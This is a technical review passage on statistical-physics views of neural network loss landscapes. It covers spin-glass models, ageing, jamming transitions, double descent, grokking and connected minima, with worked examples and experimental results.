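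Flat minima also generalise better in the teacher–student perceptron, where solutions in dense regions make fewer errors on new patterns than typical solutions. The error rates calculated for these solutions closely match those of solutions found by one of the simple heuristics. Baldassi and colleagues also trained a multilayer network with about ten million binary weights on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. It learned the training images perfectly and misclassified 1.25% of new ones. When they took a random walk from this solution through others, the error on new images rose. This is consistent with the walk having started in an especially good region, but the experiment did not include isolated solutions for comparison.

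For ordinary networks, the evidence that flatter minima generalise better is mixed. Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that large-batch training tends to reach sharper minima than small-batch training, and that these generalise worse. Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness depends on how the network is parametrised. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ might have the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and so generalise equally well, but the total curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Binary weights avoid this objection because they cannot be rescaled.

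Corrected measures of sharpness ignore such rescaling, but when Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several in 2023 on image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, the measures predicted generalisation poorly. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training choices such as the learning rate than with generalisation, and in several cases the sharper minima did better on data that differed from the training set.

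## The spin-glass model of deep network loss and its tests

Sharpness describes the loss near a single solution. Researchers have also tried to describe a deep network's whole loss landscape, to explain why large networks trained from different random weights usually perform about equally well. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues argued that, under several strong assumptions, the training loss has the same form as the energy of the spherical p-spin model, with p set by the network's depth.

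### From a network to a p-spin energy

In a feed-forward network, each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each ReLU unit is therefore either on or off. Up to a constant factor, the network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

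Y = Σ X · A · w⁽¹⁾ w⁽²⁾ ⋯ w⁽ᴴ⁾

Here X is the input where the path starts, A is 1 if every unit along the path is on and 0 otherwise, and H is the number of layers of weights.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, 1 and 2, and two hidden units. The first hidden unit has weights 3 and −1, so its sum is 1 and it is on. The second has weights −1 and −1, so its sum is −3 and it is off. If the first unit's output weight is 2, the two active paths contribute 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4, so the output is 6 − 4 = 2.

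So far everything is exact. Choromanska and colleagues then made six simplifications:

1. **Each path has its own independent Gaussian input.** In a real network, all paths that start at the same input share its value. With 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 units and one output, the model has 50,000 independent numbers where the network has 100.
2. **Each path is active with the same probability, whatever the inputs.** Averaging then replaces A with a constant. In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which units are on, and a unit that is off blocks every path through it.
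3. **The network has only Λ distinct weights, where Λ^H is the number of paths.** In support, Choromanska and colleagues cite evidence that up to 95% of the weights in a large network are redundant. But the network above has 50,500 weights and Λ is only about 224, so more than 99% would have to be redundant.
4. **Every product of H distinct weights occurs equally often.** A real path uses exactly one weight from each layer, so many of these products never occur.
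5. **The squared weights have a fixed sum.** This puts the weights on a sphere. Ordinary training has no such constraint.
6. **The loss is linear in the output.** The hinge loss, for instance, is zero when the output is correct by a large enough margin and rises linearly otherwise. The model decides between these two cases with a coin toss that ignores the output.

The loss is then the spherical p-spin energy with p = H, up to constants. The Λ distinct weights act as the spins, and the independent Gaussian inputs as the random coefficients.

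The critical-point counts of Auffinger and colleagues now apply to the loss, so almost all critical points with few or no descending directions lie in a band between the minimum energy and the threshold energy. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples, ends in this band, where every minimum is about equally good. Finding the global minimum would take exponentially long, but they did not think it was worth finding because it often overfits the training data.

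The gap between the threshold and the minimum energy widens as p increases, so the claim that all minima in the band are nearly equivalent is weaker for deeper networks.

### What the model leaves out

Replacing the activations with a constant removes the network's non-linear response to its inputs. The labels disappear too, because flipping the sign of symmetric random noise does not change its statistics. The final energy also has no sum over training examples, so the model cannot describe how the landscape depends on training set size. Later experiments found this dependence to be very important.

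Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions were "possibly unrealistic", and *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015) asked whether some of them could be dropped. The case for the model therefore rested largely on experiments. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units in a single layer, on MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. After rescaling, the test losses varied less in larger networks, as the final energies did in larger simulated spin glasses. In networks with up to 100 hidden units, the loss fell along only about 1% of the directions at the solutions. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, which supports the view that searching for the lowest training loss brings little benefit in large networks.

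None of this is strong evidence for the p-spin model in particular. Many large random systems vary less as they grow, whatever their landscape. The networks in the experiment also have only one hidden layer, so H = 2, and the p-spin model with p = 2 has only two minima, both at the lowest energy. The model therefore predicts a band of zero width for these networks.

Later work extended the mapping but kept most of the assumptions. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) applied it to networks with shortcut connections, whose paths differ in length, so the result is a mixed model instead of a pure one. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU units. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), still describes the independence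 and redundancy assumptions as unverified for practical networks. Researchers still use random matrix theory to study the curvature of the loss, and many continue to expect critical points at high loss to be saddles.

### Saddles and flat directions

In 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues published experimental evidence that critical points of neural network losses resemble those of Gaussian random functions in many dimensions. At high loss, critical points are saddles with many descending directions, while local minima have losses close to the lowest. A rough calculation shows why poor minima should be rare. If each of 100 directions were independently equally likely to curve up or down, all would curve up with probability 2^(−100). Many kinds of random functions share this pattern, so finding it in networks does not show that the loss has the p-spin form.

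Huang and Deng point to deep linear networks, which have no activation function, as a case where saddles can be especially troublesome. Every local minimum of the squared loss in these networks is a global minimum, but some saddles have no direction of negative curvature. With one weight per layer, two layers can give the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². Its curvatures at the origin are 2 and −2, so a small disturbance grows quickly. With three layers the loss is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and all its curvatures at the origin are zero. Descent can still leave the origin, but very slowly at first.

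Measurements of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, show another departure from the p-spin model. According to Huang and Deng, the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and a bulk concentrated near zero. At the p-spin threshold, the eigenvalues follow a semicircle that starts at zero, and only about 0.17% of them lie in the lowest 1% of their range. Trained networks have far more nearly flat directions. Their losses change mainly along a few steep directions, and training paths tend to align with these. Levent Sagun and colleagues also found pairs of solutions joined by a straight line along which the loss stays equally low, an example of the connected minima discussed in the next section.

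### Ageing in small and large networks

If training resembles a quench in the p-spin model, networks should age. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, tested this with the mean squared displacement of the weights:

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²

For spins on the sphere this equals 2(1 − C), where C is the two-time correlation of the p-spin theory. A system ages if it takes longer to move a given distance the longer it has been running.

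They used four networks: one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, and ResNet18, a residual network with about 20 million weights. They trained these on MNIST and on two sets of small colour images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most cases they continued long after the network had reached perfect accuracy on the training set.

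Training went through three stages. The loss first stayed roughly constant, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. The networks aged during this second stage. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. Displacement curves for different starting times then nearly coincided once corrected for the strength of the SGD noise, which suggests that the weights were diffusing along the bottom of the landscape.

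In the p-spin model, by contrast, the energy stays above the minimum and ageing continues. The displacement also pauses at a plateau in that model, but it did not in these networks. The networks' ageing probably did not come from crossing barriers, because it also occurred in the one with 10,000 hidden units, and networks of that type are expected to have no barriers when they are wide enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attributed the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions.

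When they cut the hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, still on CIFAR-10, the network behaved much more like a glass. Its loss levelled off well above zero, and its displacement had a plateau followed by ageing. They conjectured a phase transition between an easy phase, where the network has more than enough weights to fit its data, and a glassy phase, where it has too few.

This comparison explains more than the original spin-glass argument because it accounts for dataset size. However, the evidence for the glassy phase came from one very small network, and the evidence for diffusion was less clear at the largest scale because the ResNet18 runs were too short to fully reach the final stage.

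### Closer to the transition

Hertz and Tyrcha (2024), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, examined the boundary between the two phases. They trained networks to predict the next chord in Bach chorales, with up to 200 units in each layer and feedback connections within layers. For each depth, they estimated the critical width w_c, below which a network could never reach a given low loss. Just above it, the training time needed grew roughly as

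1/(w − w_c)

With two hidden layers and a target loss of 0.01 bits per output, the critical width w_c was about 64. A network of width 74 should therefore take about twice as long to reach that loss as one of width 84. Deeper networks had fewer weights at the critical width, about 15,000 with five hidden layers compared with 21,000 with one.

Below the critical width, weight fluctuations depended only on the ratio of elapsed time to the network's age, as correlations in the pure p-spin model do on long time scales. Above that width, this relation held at first but broke down as the loss approached the floor set by SGD noise. The agreement with spin glasses is thus closest for networks too small to fit their data. The critical widths concern only training loss. In the runs where Hertz and Tyrcha measured test loss, it reached its minimum early and then rose.

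Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, ran a broader set of tests on about 10,000 networks. Each network had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and learned to tell even digits from odd ones using ten features computed from each MNIST image. They also repeated the main tests on CIFAR-10.

They first tested the shape of the landscape by adding a penalty of (λ/2)|W|² to the loss. At λ = 0.04, ten networks with different starting points all ended with every weight near zero, so the landscape effectively had a single minimum. At λ = 0.01, they ended in distinct minima with a range of losses. Without the penalty, networks could fit the MNIST data almost exactly above about 0.18 weights per image, or 10,800 weights for 60,000 images. Even above this density, whether a network succeeded depended strongly on its starting point.

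They then added thermal noise and measured how long the weights took to move a small fixed distance. In a glass, this time grows enormously as the temperature falls, and the motion pauses at a plateau while neighbouring particles trap one another. The networks showed neither effect. For networks with too few weights or with a penalty, the time stopped depending on temperature once the slope of the loss outweighed the noise. For networks with more than enough weights, the time grew only in inverse proportion to temperature, as it would on a flat surface.

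Ageing appeared at low temperature in the penalised networks and in those with too few weights, but never in those with more than enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues had seen large networks age too, but only while the loss was still falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after some initial training, and they suggest that their larger networks had by then reached a flat region with nearly zero loss. The two studies differ on whether small networks show a plateau. This may depend on the architecture or the kind of noise, since Baity-Jesi and colleagues used SGD. Kerr Winter and Janssen's waiting times also spanned less than a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to compare the ageing with a particular law.

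### Exact minima in two-layer networks

Some local minima have a regular structure that the spin-glass model does not contain. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) calculates minima exactly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in a setting where a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network on Gaussian inputs. The loss is averaged over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set, so it depends only on the overlaps between the hidden units' weight vectors, whatever the input dimension.

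When the student and teacher had the same number of hidden units, descent often ended in local minima with a few discrete loss values. Each value corresponds to a specific number of student units that point away from their teacher units. The other units compensate, which keeps the reversed ones from turning towards their teachers.

If a unit should output max(0, z) but outputs max(0, −z), the error is z. Other units can correct this error because a ReLU's output has a linear part: max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2. In a network with 17 hidden units and perpendicular teacher weight vectors, each of the other 16 can add one-eighth of the reversed unit's teacher vector to its own weights. Their linear parts then supply 16 × ½ × z/8 = z. This adjustment alone cuts the loss from 0.5 to about 0.03, which leaves the reversed unit little error to correct.

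Huang and colleagues simulated the learning equations from 10,000 starting points for a teacher with 17 hidden units. With 17 or 18 student units, the final losses clustered at the predicted values. With 19, most runs ended with a loss near zero, though some minima with more reversed units can remain when student units are added. These results contradict the idea that poor minima are always negligible in practice, and show that even two extra units can make them much harder to reach. The networks were much smaller than those in practical use, but the results do not rely on the independence assumptions of the spin-glass model.

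### Overlaps between neurons and between representations

Two recent projects calculate spin-glass quantities from individual trained networks, but neither treats the weights as spins. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a spin and used the trained weights as couplings between them. The main tests used three layers of 256 neurons. Li sampled 1,000 configurations at each temperature and calculated their average absolute overlap. At low temperature, trained networks had much larger overlaps than random ones. The overlaps also began to rise only after training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, so they may reflect changes that loss and accuracy miss. However, the overlaps describe patterns of neuron activity in an artificial system and do not directly measure the loss landscape.

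*High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) instead measured overlaps between the codes that an autoencoder assigns to different images. An autoencoder compresses each image into a code, which is a list of numbers (128 in one MNIST experiment), and reconstructs the image from it. Changing the training penalty moved the codes from nearly perpendicular directions to a more ordered arrangement, which improved image generation and the detection of unusual inputs. The link to replica symmetry breaking is loose because replicas in a spin glass share the same couplings, whereas each image here defines its own energy function.

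### Grokking as slow relaxation

In some tasks, a network fits its training data early but performs at chance level on new data until much later, when its test accuracy suddenly rises. This is called grokking. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that grokking is a form of glass relaxation. In their account, a rapid fall in the loss leaves the network in a small region of solutions that memorise the data, much as rapid cooling traps a liquid in a glassy state, and the network then drifts slowly towards the much larger set of solutions that generalise.

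In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the training dynamics. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models, to compute (x² + y) mod 67. The distance its weights moved in 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 at the start to 0.01 after 100 passes, and to about 0.0001 by the end of 10,000. They also split training runs into copies and gave each copy a different tiny random disturbance. Copies split at the start drifted apart in two stages, separated by a plateau during memorisation. Copies split after 100 or 1,000 passes stayed almost identical for a long time, which they interpreted as ageing.

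They then tried to speed up generalisation by randomly swapping 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the training path became nearly straight. Physicists use similar swaps to help simulated glasses reach equilibrium. The swaps greatly shortened the delay, but large random noise had a similar effect.

The experiments show that extra movement through weight space can help this small network generalise, but they are weaker evidence that the network behaves like a glass. Copies that barely move will stay similar in almost any landscape, and the movement kept slowing even after the network had generalised.

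*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) supports a simpler explanation, that the delay is set by weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct value of w₂ is zero, and x₂ happens to be zero in every training example. The training data then don't constrain w₂, and a penalty of (λ/2)w₂² makes it shrink as e^(−λt). If w₂ starts at 10, it takes a time of 4.6/λ to reach 0.1. Until then, the model can fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new examples where x₂ is not zero.

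*Generalization in Learning* (2026) also describes grokking as movement among solutions with zero training loss, but attributes the drift to entropy, which moves the network towards regions with more solutions. Neither explanation requires the network to cross barriers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes solvable models in which even linear estimators show grokking. With squared loss, a linear model has a convex landscape with no separate valleys, so a long delay before generalisation is not by itself evidence of a glassy landscape.

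## What extra parameters do to the landscape

In the ageing experiments, networks behaved most like glasses when they had too few weights to fit their training data. Fitting the data is a constraint satisfaction problem with continuous variables. With P training examples and N weights, the constraint density is α = P/N. Adding weights lowers this density, as removing clauses does in a K-SAT formula. When the density is too high, fitting fails, and physicists have compared this transition to jamming, in which loose particles pack into a rigid solid.

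### The perceptron as a packing problem

Franz and Parisi (2015), in *The simplest model of jamming*, made the comparison exact for the spherical perceptron, which has real-valued weights with Σ Wᵢ² = N. Each random pattern ξ imposes the constraint

(1/√N) Σᵢ Wᵢ ξᵢ ≥ κ

If ξ has the same length as W, the constraint keeps W at least a fixed distance from the point −ξ. Training then means placing a particle on a sphere so that it avoids αN random obstacles. As α or κ increases, the allowed region shrinks to a point and the particle jams.

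For κ ≥ 0, the allowed region is convex. At κ = 1, jamming occurs at α ≈ 0.52, where the particle touches about 0.44N obstacles. For κ < 0, a case known as the negative perceptron, the region is not convex and can break into pieces. The particle then touches exactly N obstacles at jamming, one for each weight. This property, called isostaticity, is also found in packed spheres.

The negative perceptron also shares two exponents with hard spheres in high dimensions. The density of constraints satisfied by a small margin r scales as r^(−γ), with γ ≈ 0.413. The density of contacts carrying a small force F scales as F^θ, with θ ≈ 0.423. Because of the first law, shrinking r by a factor of 100 reduces the number of constraints within r of failing by a factor of only about 15. With so many constraints close to failing, a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of changes in which constraints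 are active.

*Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) finds that jamming in the negative perceptron always occurs with full replica symmetry breaking. The power laws do seem to be linked to broken symmetry, since random linear programming, a convex problem that Franz and Parisi also solved, has N contacts at jamming but no power laws.

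### Counting constraints in a deep network

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, extended the comparison to deep networks with a squared hinge loss. An example with label y = ±1 and network output f has the overlap

Δ = ε − y f

where ε is the required margin. The example adds Δ²/2 to the loss if Δ is positive and nothing otherwise, just as two soft spheres repel only when they overlap.

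Counting constraints shows when descent can get stuck at a positive loss. Let N_Δ be the number of unsatisfied examples. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian is

Σ ∇Δ ∇Δᵀ + Σ Δ ∇∇Δ, summed over the unsatisfied examples

Each example adds curvature to the first sum in only one direction, so that sum is zero in at least N − N_Δ directions. Suppose the second sum curves downwards in C₀N directions. If these two numbers add up to more than N, some direction belongs to both sets, and the loss falls along it. With 1,000 weights, 400 unsatisfied examples and C₀ = 1/2, the numbers are 600 and 500, so at least 100 independent directions lead down. A minimum with positive loss therefore needs

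N_Δ ≥ C₀N

There are only P examples, so no such minimum exists when N > P/C₀. The smallest network that descent can train to zero loss therefore has N* ≤ P/C₀ weights.

For networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), Geiger and colleagues measured C₀ ≈ 0.43, which gives a bound of about 2.3 weights per example. ReLU networks have C₀ = 1/2, but kinks in their loss can hold a minimum in place along another 21% to 25% of the directions. This weakens the bound to N* ≤ 4P.

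The argument has gaps. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) gives a non-rigorous derivation of C₀ = 1/2 for ReLU networks with random data, and otherwise relies on measurements. The count also includes only weights that affect the output. If every unit in a layer is off for all the examples, the output is constant, and training can get stuck even in a huge network.

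### The measured transition

Geiger and colleagues trained networks of about 8,000 weights on random inputs with random labels. The loss reached zero for P/N below 2.8 and stayed positive above 2.9. Between these values, N_Δ/N jumped from zero to about 0.75. Networks with two, three and five hidden layers behaved almost identically, so depth did not help them memorise random data.

The transition comes at about 0.35 weights per example, while the upper bound is four. Counting constraints explains why a large enough network avoids bad minima, and why N* grows no faster than P, but it overestimates N* by a factor of about 11.

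On MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, N* was much smaller than for random data and grew more slowly with P. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) reports more generally that networks need fewer weights to fit a rule that is easier to learn.

| System | Active constraints per variable at jamming | θ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spheres, negative perceptron | 1 | 0.423 | 0.413 |
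| Deep ReLU networks, random data | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Deep tanh networks, random data | – | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Deep ReLU networks, MNIST | 0.5 | – | 0.25 |

Deep networks jam with fewer than N active constraints, as packed ellipses do. Two touching spheres always separate when they move sideways. This corresponds to C₀ = 1 and means that a jammed packing of spheres needs at least N contacts. Ellipses can also rotate, and some rotations push them closer together.

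Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, found that two-layer networks with a few hidden units and a fixed output layer have the same exponents as jammed spheres, so a hidden layer alone does not change them. No theory yet predicts the exponents for deep networks, and Geiger and colleagues fitted those exponents over only about two powers of ten.

The bound is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result that descent gets trapped in small ReLU networks. Their loss averages over all possible inputs, so P is infinite and minima with positive loss can exist at any N. Their extra hidden units made the student larger than its teacher but did not give it more weights than examples.

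### The peak in test error

As Spigler and colleagues enlarged networks with five hidden layers, the test error on MNIST first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at the transition, N*, and finally declined slowly. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Classical statistics would lead us to expect any model with more parameters than it needs to fit noise and predict badly, but Spigler and colleagues found this only near the transition. The peak disappeared when they stopped training at the point where test error was lowest.

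Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, traced the peak to the size of the network's output. Multiplying the output by 10 turns a margin of 0.1 into a margin of 1. A network just above N* can fit the data only with a tiny margin relative to its output, roughly in proportion to N − N*. To reach the required margin, it has to scale up its output as

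|f| ∝ 1/(N − N*)

A network 1% above the transition therefore needs outputs ten times larger than one 10% above it. Networks with different starting weights also differ more closer to the transition, which makes predictions on new images erratic. The measured outputs followed this law fairly well, although seeing it close to N* required longer training.

Far above N*, the differences between networks shrink as N^(−1/4). Small shifts in the boundary between the two classes raise the test error in proportion to the square of the shift, so the excess error should fall as N^(−1/2). When Geiger, Jacot and colleagues fitted the exponent to the data, they got −0.42. Their fitted curve for 10,000 MNIST images gives an error of about 6.6% at 100,000 weights, 5.9% at a million, and 5.4% in the limit of infinite N.

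If larger networks do better because they vary less, averaging several small ones should also work. On CIFAR-10, single convolutional networks a little above the transition classified 67% to 72% of the test images correctly, and the widest got about 77.5%. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks with 64 filters per layer gave 80.7%, with far fewer weights in total than one of the widest networks. This supports the explanation, and here averaging small networks worked better than using a single very wide one.

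### Two transitions with binary weights

The counting argument relies on curvature, so it does not apply to binary weights. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, studied what extra parameters do in that case. Each input consists of D hidden Gaussian numbers ξₖ, and a binary perceptron, the teacher, labels it. The student sees only N random features of the input and gives each one a weight of ±1:

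output = sign[Σᵢ Wᵢ sign(Σₖ Fₖᵢ ξₖ)]

Training changes the weights Wᵢ but not the random numbers Fₖᵢ. With P and D fixed, adding features lowers α = P/N without making the teacher's rule harder.

The replica method gives two transitions as N grows. Solutions first appear at the interpolation transition, α_c. When P is much smaller than D, the labels are effectively random for the student, and α_c takes the binary perceptron's value of 0.833, or 1.2 features per example. The second, the local-entropy transition, occurs at a lower density, α_LE.

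Between the two transitions, perfect fits exist but are hard to find. Typical solutions are isolated, and the rare clusters are small and disconnected. Zecchina and Perrupato describe this region as conjecturally hard for all efficient algorithms. At α_LE, new solutions connect the clusters around high-margin solutions to form a large dense region.

Baldassi and colleagues located α_LE by raising the required margin until almost no solutions remained, then calculating how many ordinary solutions surrounded the remaining ones. They tested the prediction on 603 training examples with D = 201, using four algorithms that included simulated annealing, a message-passing method that seeks out dense regions, and a version of gradient descent for binary weights. None fitted all the examples at densities above α_LE. This is good evidence that the second transition matters more for training, but problems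 this small can't show that every efficient algorithm must fail there.

Adding features to the student never eliminates the isolated solutions, so the landscape never becomes effectively convex. These solutions remain exponentially more numerous than those in the dense region, and they generalise worse. Geiger and colleagues' bound does not rule them out, because it excludes only minima with positive loss and these solutions fit every example.

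### How a spare unit connects two solutions

In networks with continuous weights, extra units can join solutions that would otherwise be separate. For example, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The two units have input weights 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1. Swapping the units gives another solution, with input weights −1 and 1. Halfway along the straight line between these solutions, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero too. A curved path also has to leave the set of solutions, because each input weight must pass through zero to change sign. When one weight is zero, the other unit can respond only to positive x or only to negative x.

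A third unit with an output weight of zero makes a path possible:

1. Set the third unit's input weight to 1, then gradually transfer the first unit's output weight to it.
2. The first unit no longer affects the output, so change its input weight to −1. Then transfer the second unit's output weight to it.
3. Change the second unit's input weight to 1, and transfer the third unit's output weight to it.

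The network computes |x| at every point along the path. Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that, more generally, if the smallest network that fits the data has isolated solutions that differ only in the order of their units, adding one unit to each layer connects them all.

Huang and Deng describe a stronger theorem by Quynh Nguyen for sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. For any loss value, all the weight settings with lower loss form one connected set, so there are no separate valleys. But the theorem applies only when the first hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are training examples. For MNIST that means 120,000 units, far more than practical networks have.

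### Low-loss paths in trained networks

Experiments have found low-loss paths between solutions in much narrower networks. In 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues trained residual and densely connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then connected pairs of solutions with a chain of intermediate networks and adjusted the chain to lower its loss. Training and test loss were almost constant along the final paths. Timur Garipov and colleagues independently found that a path with a single bend was enough. They trained the network at the bend to keep the loss low along both segments, and their examples included a 164-layer residual network.

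These results rule out high barriers between the tested solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the isolated valleys of the p-spin model. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the landscape, because the experiments compare only solutions that training finds.

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a barrier, partly because the same units may appear in a different order, as in the |x| example. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering the units of one network would usually remove the barrier. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues achieved this for residual networks on CIFAR-10 with layers up to 32 times wider than usual, but a barrier remained in narrower networks.

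Keller Jordan and colleagues then found that averaging two aligned networks makes the activity of the hidden units vary too little between inputs. Correcting this cut the remaining barrier by 90% for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and by 74% for a 50-layer one on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

Language models gave a clearer exception. In 2022, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model to classify text and found that the solutions fell into groups, with large barriers on the straight lines between groups. On one task, the groups also generalised differently: one relied mainly on which words appeared, while the other made more use of sentence structure. A curved path might still connect the groups, but the result shows that solutions with similar test scores can lie in distinct regions.

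Transformers also have symmetries beyond reordering units, such as certain rotations of their internal coordinates. In 2025, Alexander Theus and colleagues accounted for these and found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 language models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so whether the largest models are connected this way remains open.

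### Star-shaped sets of solutions

A set is star-shaped if it has a centre from which straight paths reach every other point without leaving the set. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (2023) finds this kind of structure at low constraint density. Solutions with a high enough margin connect to almost any other solution along the shortest arc on the sphere, although the shortest arc between two ordinary solutions may leave the solution set.

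A solution with a margin of at least qκ is guaranteed a path to any solution with which it has overlap q or more. To see why the margin matters, let κ = −1 and take two solutions with overlap 0.5 that both give a sum of exactly −1 on the same pattern. Halfway between them, the weights must be scaled up to return to the sphere, and the sum becomes −2/√3 ≈ −1.15, which violates the constraint. If the second solution instead has a margin of at least −0.5, every point on the arc between them satisfies every constraint.

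As α rises, the constraints allow fewer high-margin solutions, and simulations suggest that these simple connections eventually break down. Ankit Sonthalia and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the solutions found by training deep networks also form a star-shaped set, if the units can be reordered. They trained central networks that had low-loss straight paths to other, independently trained solutions. These tests can support the conjecture only for the solutions sampled, but they did not need the very wide layers that straight low-loss paths between ordinary solutions often require.
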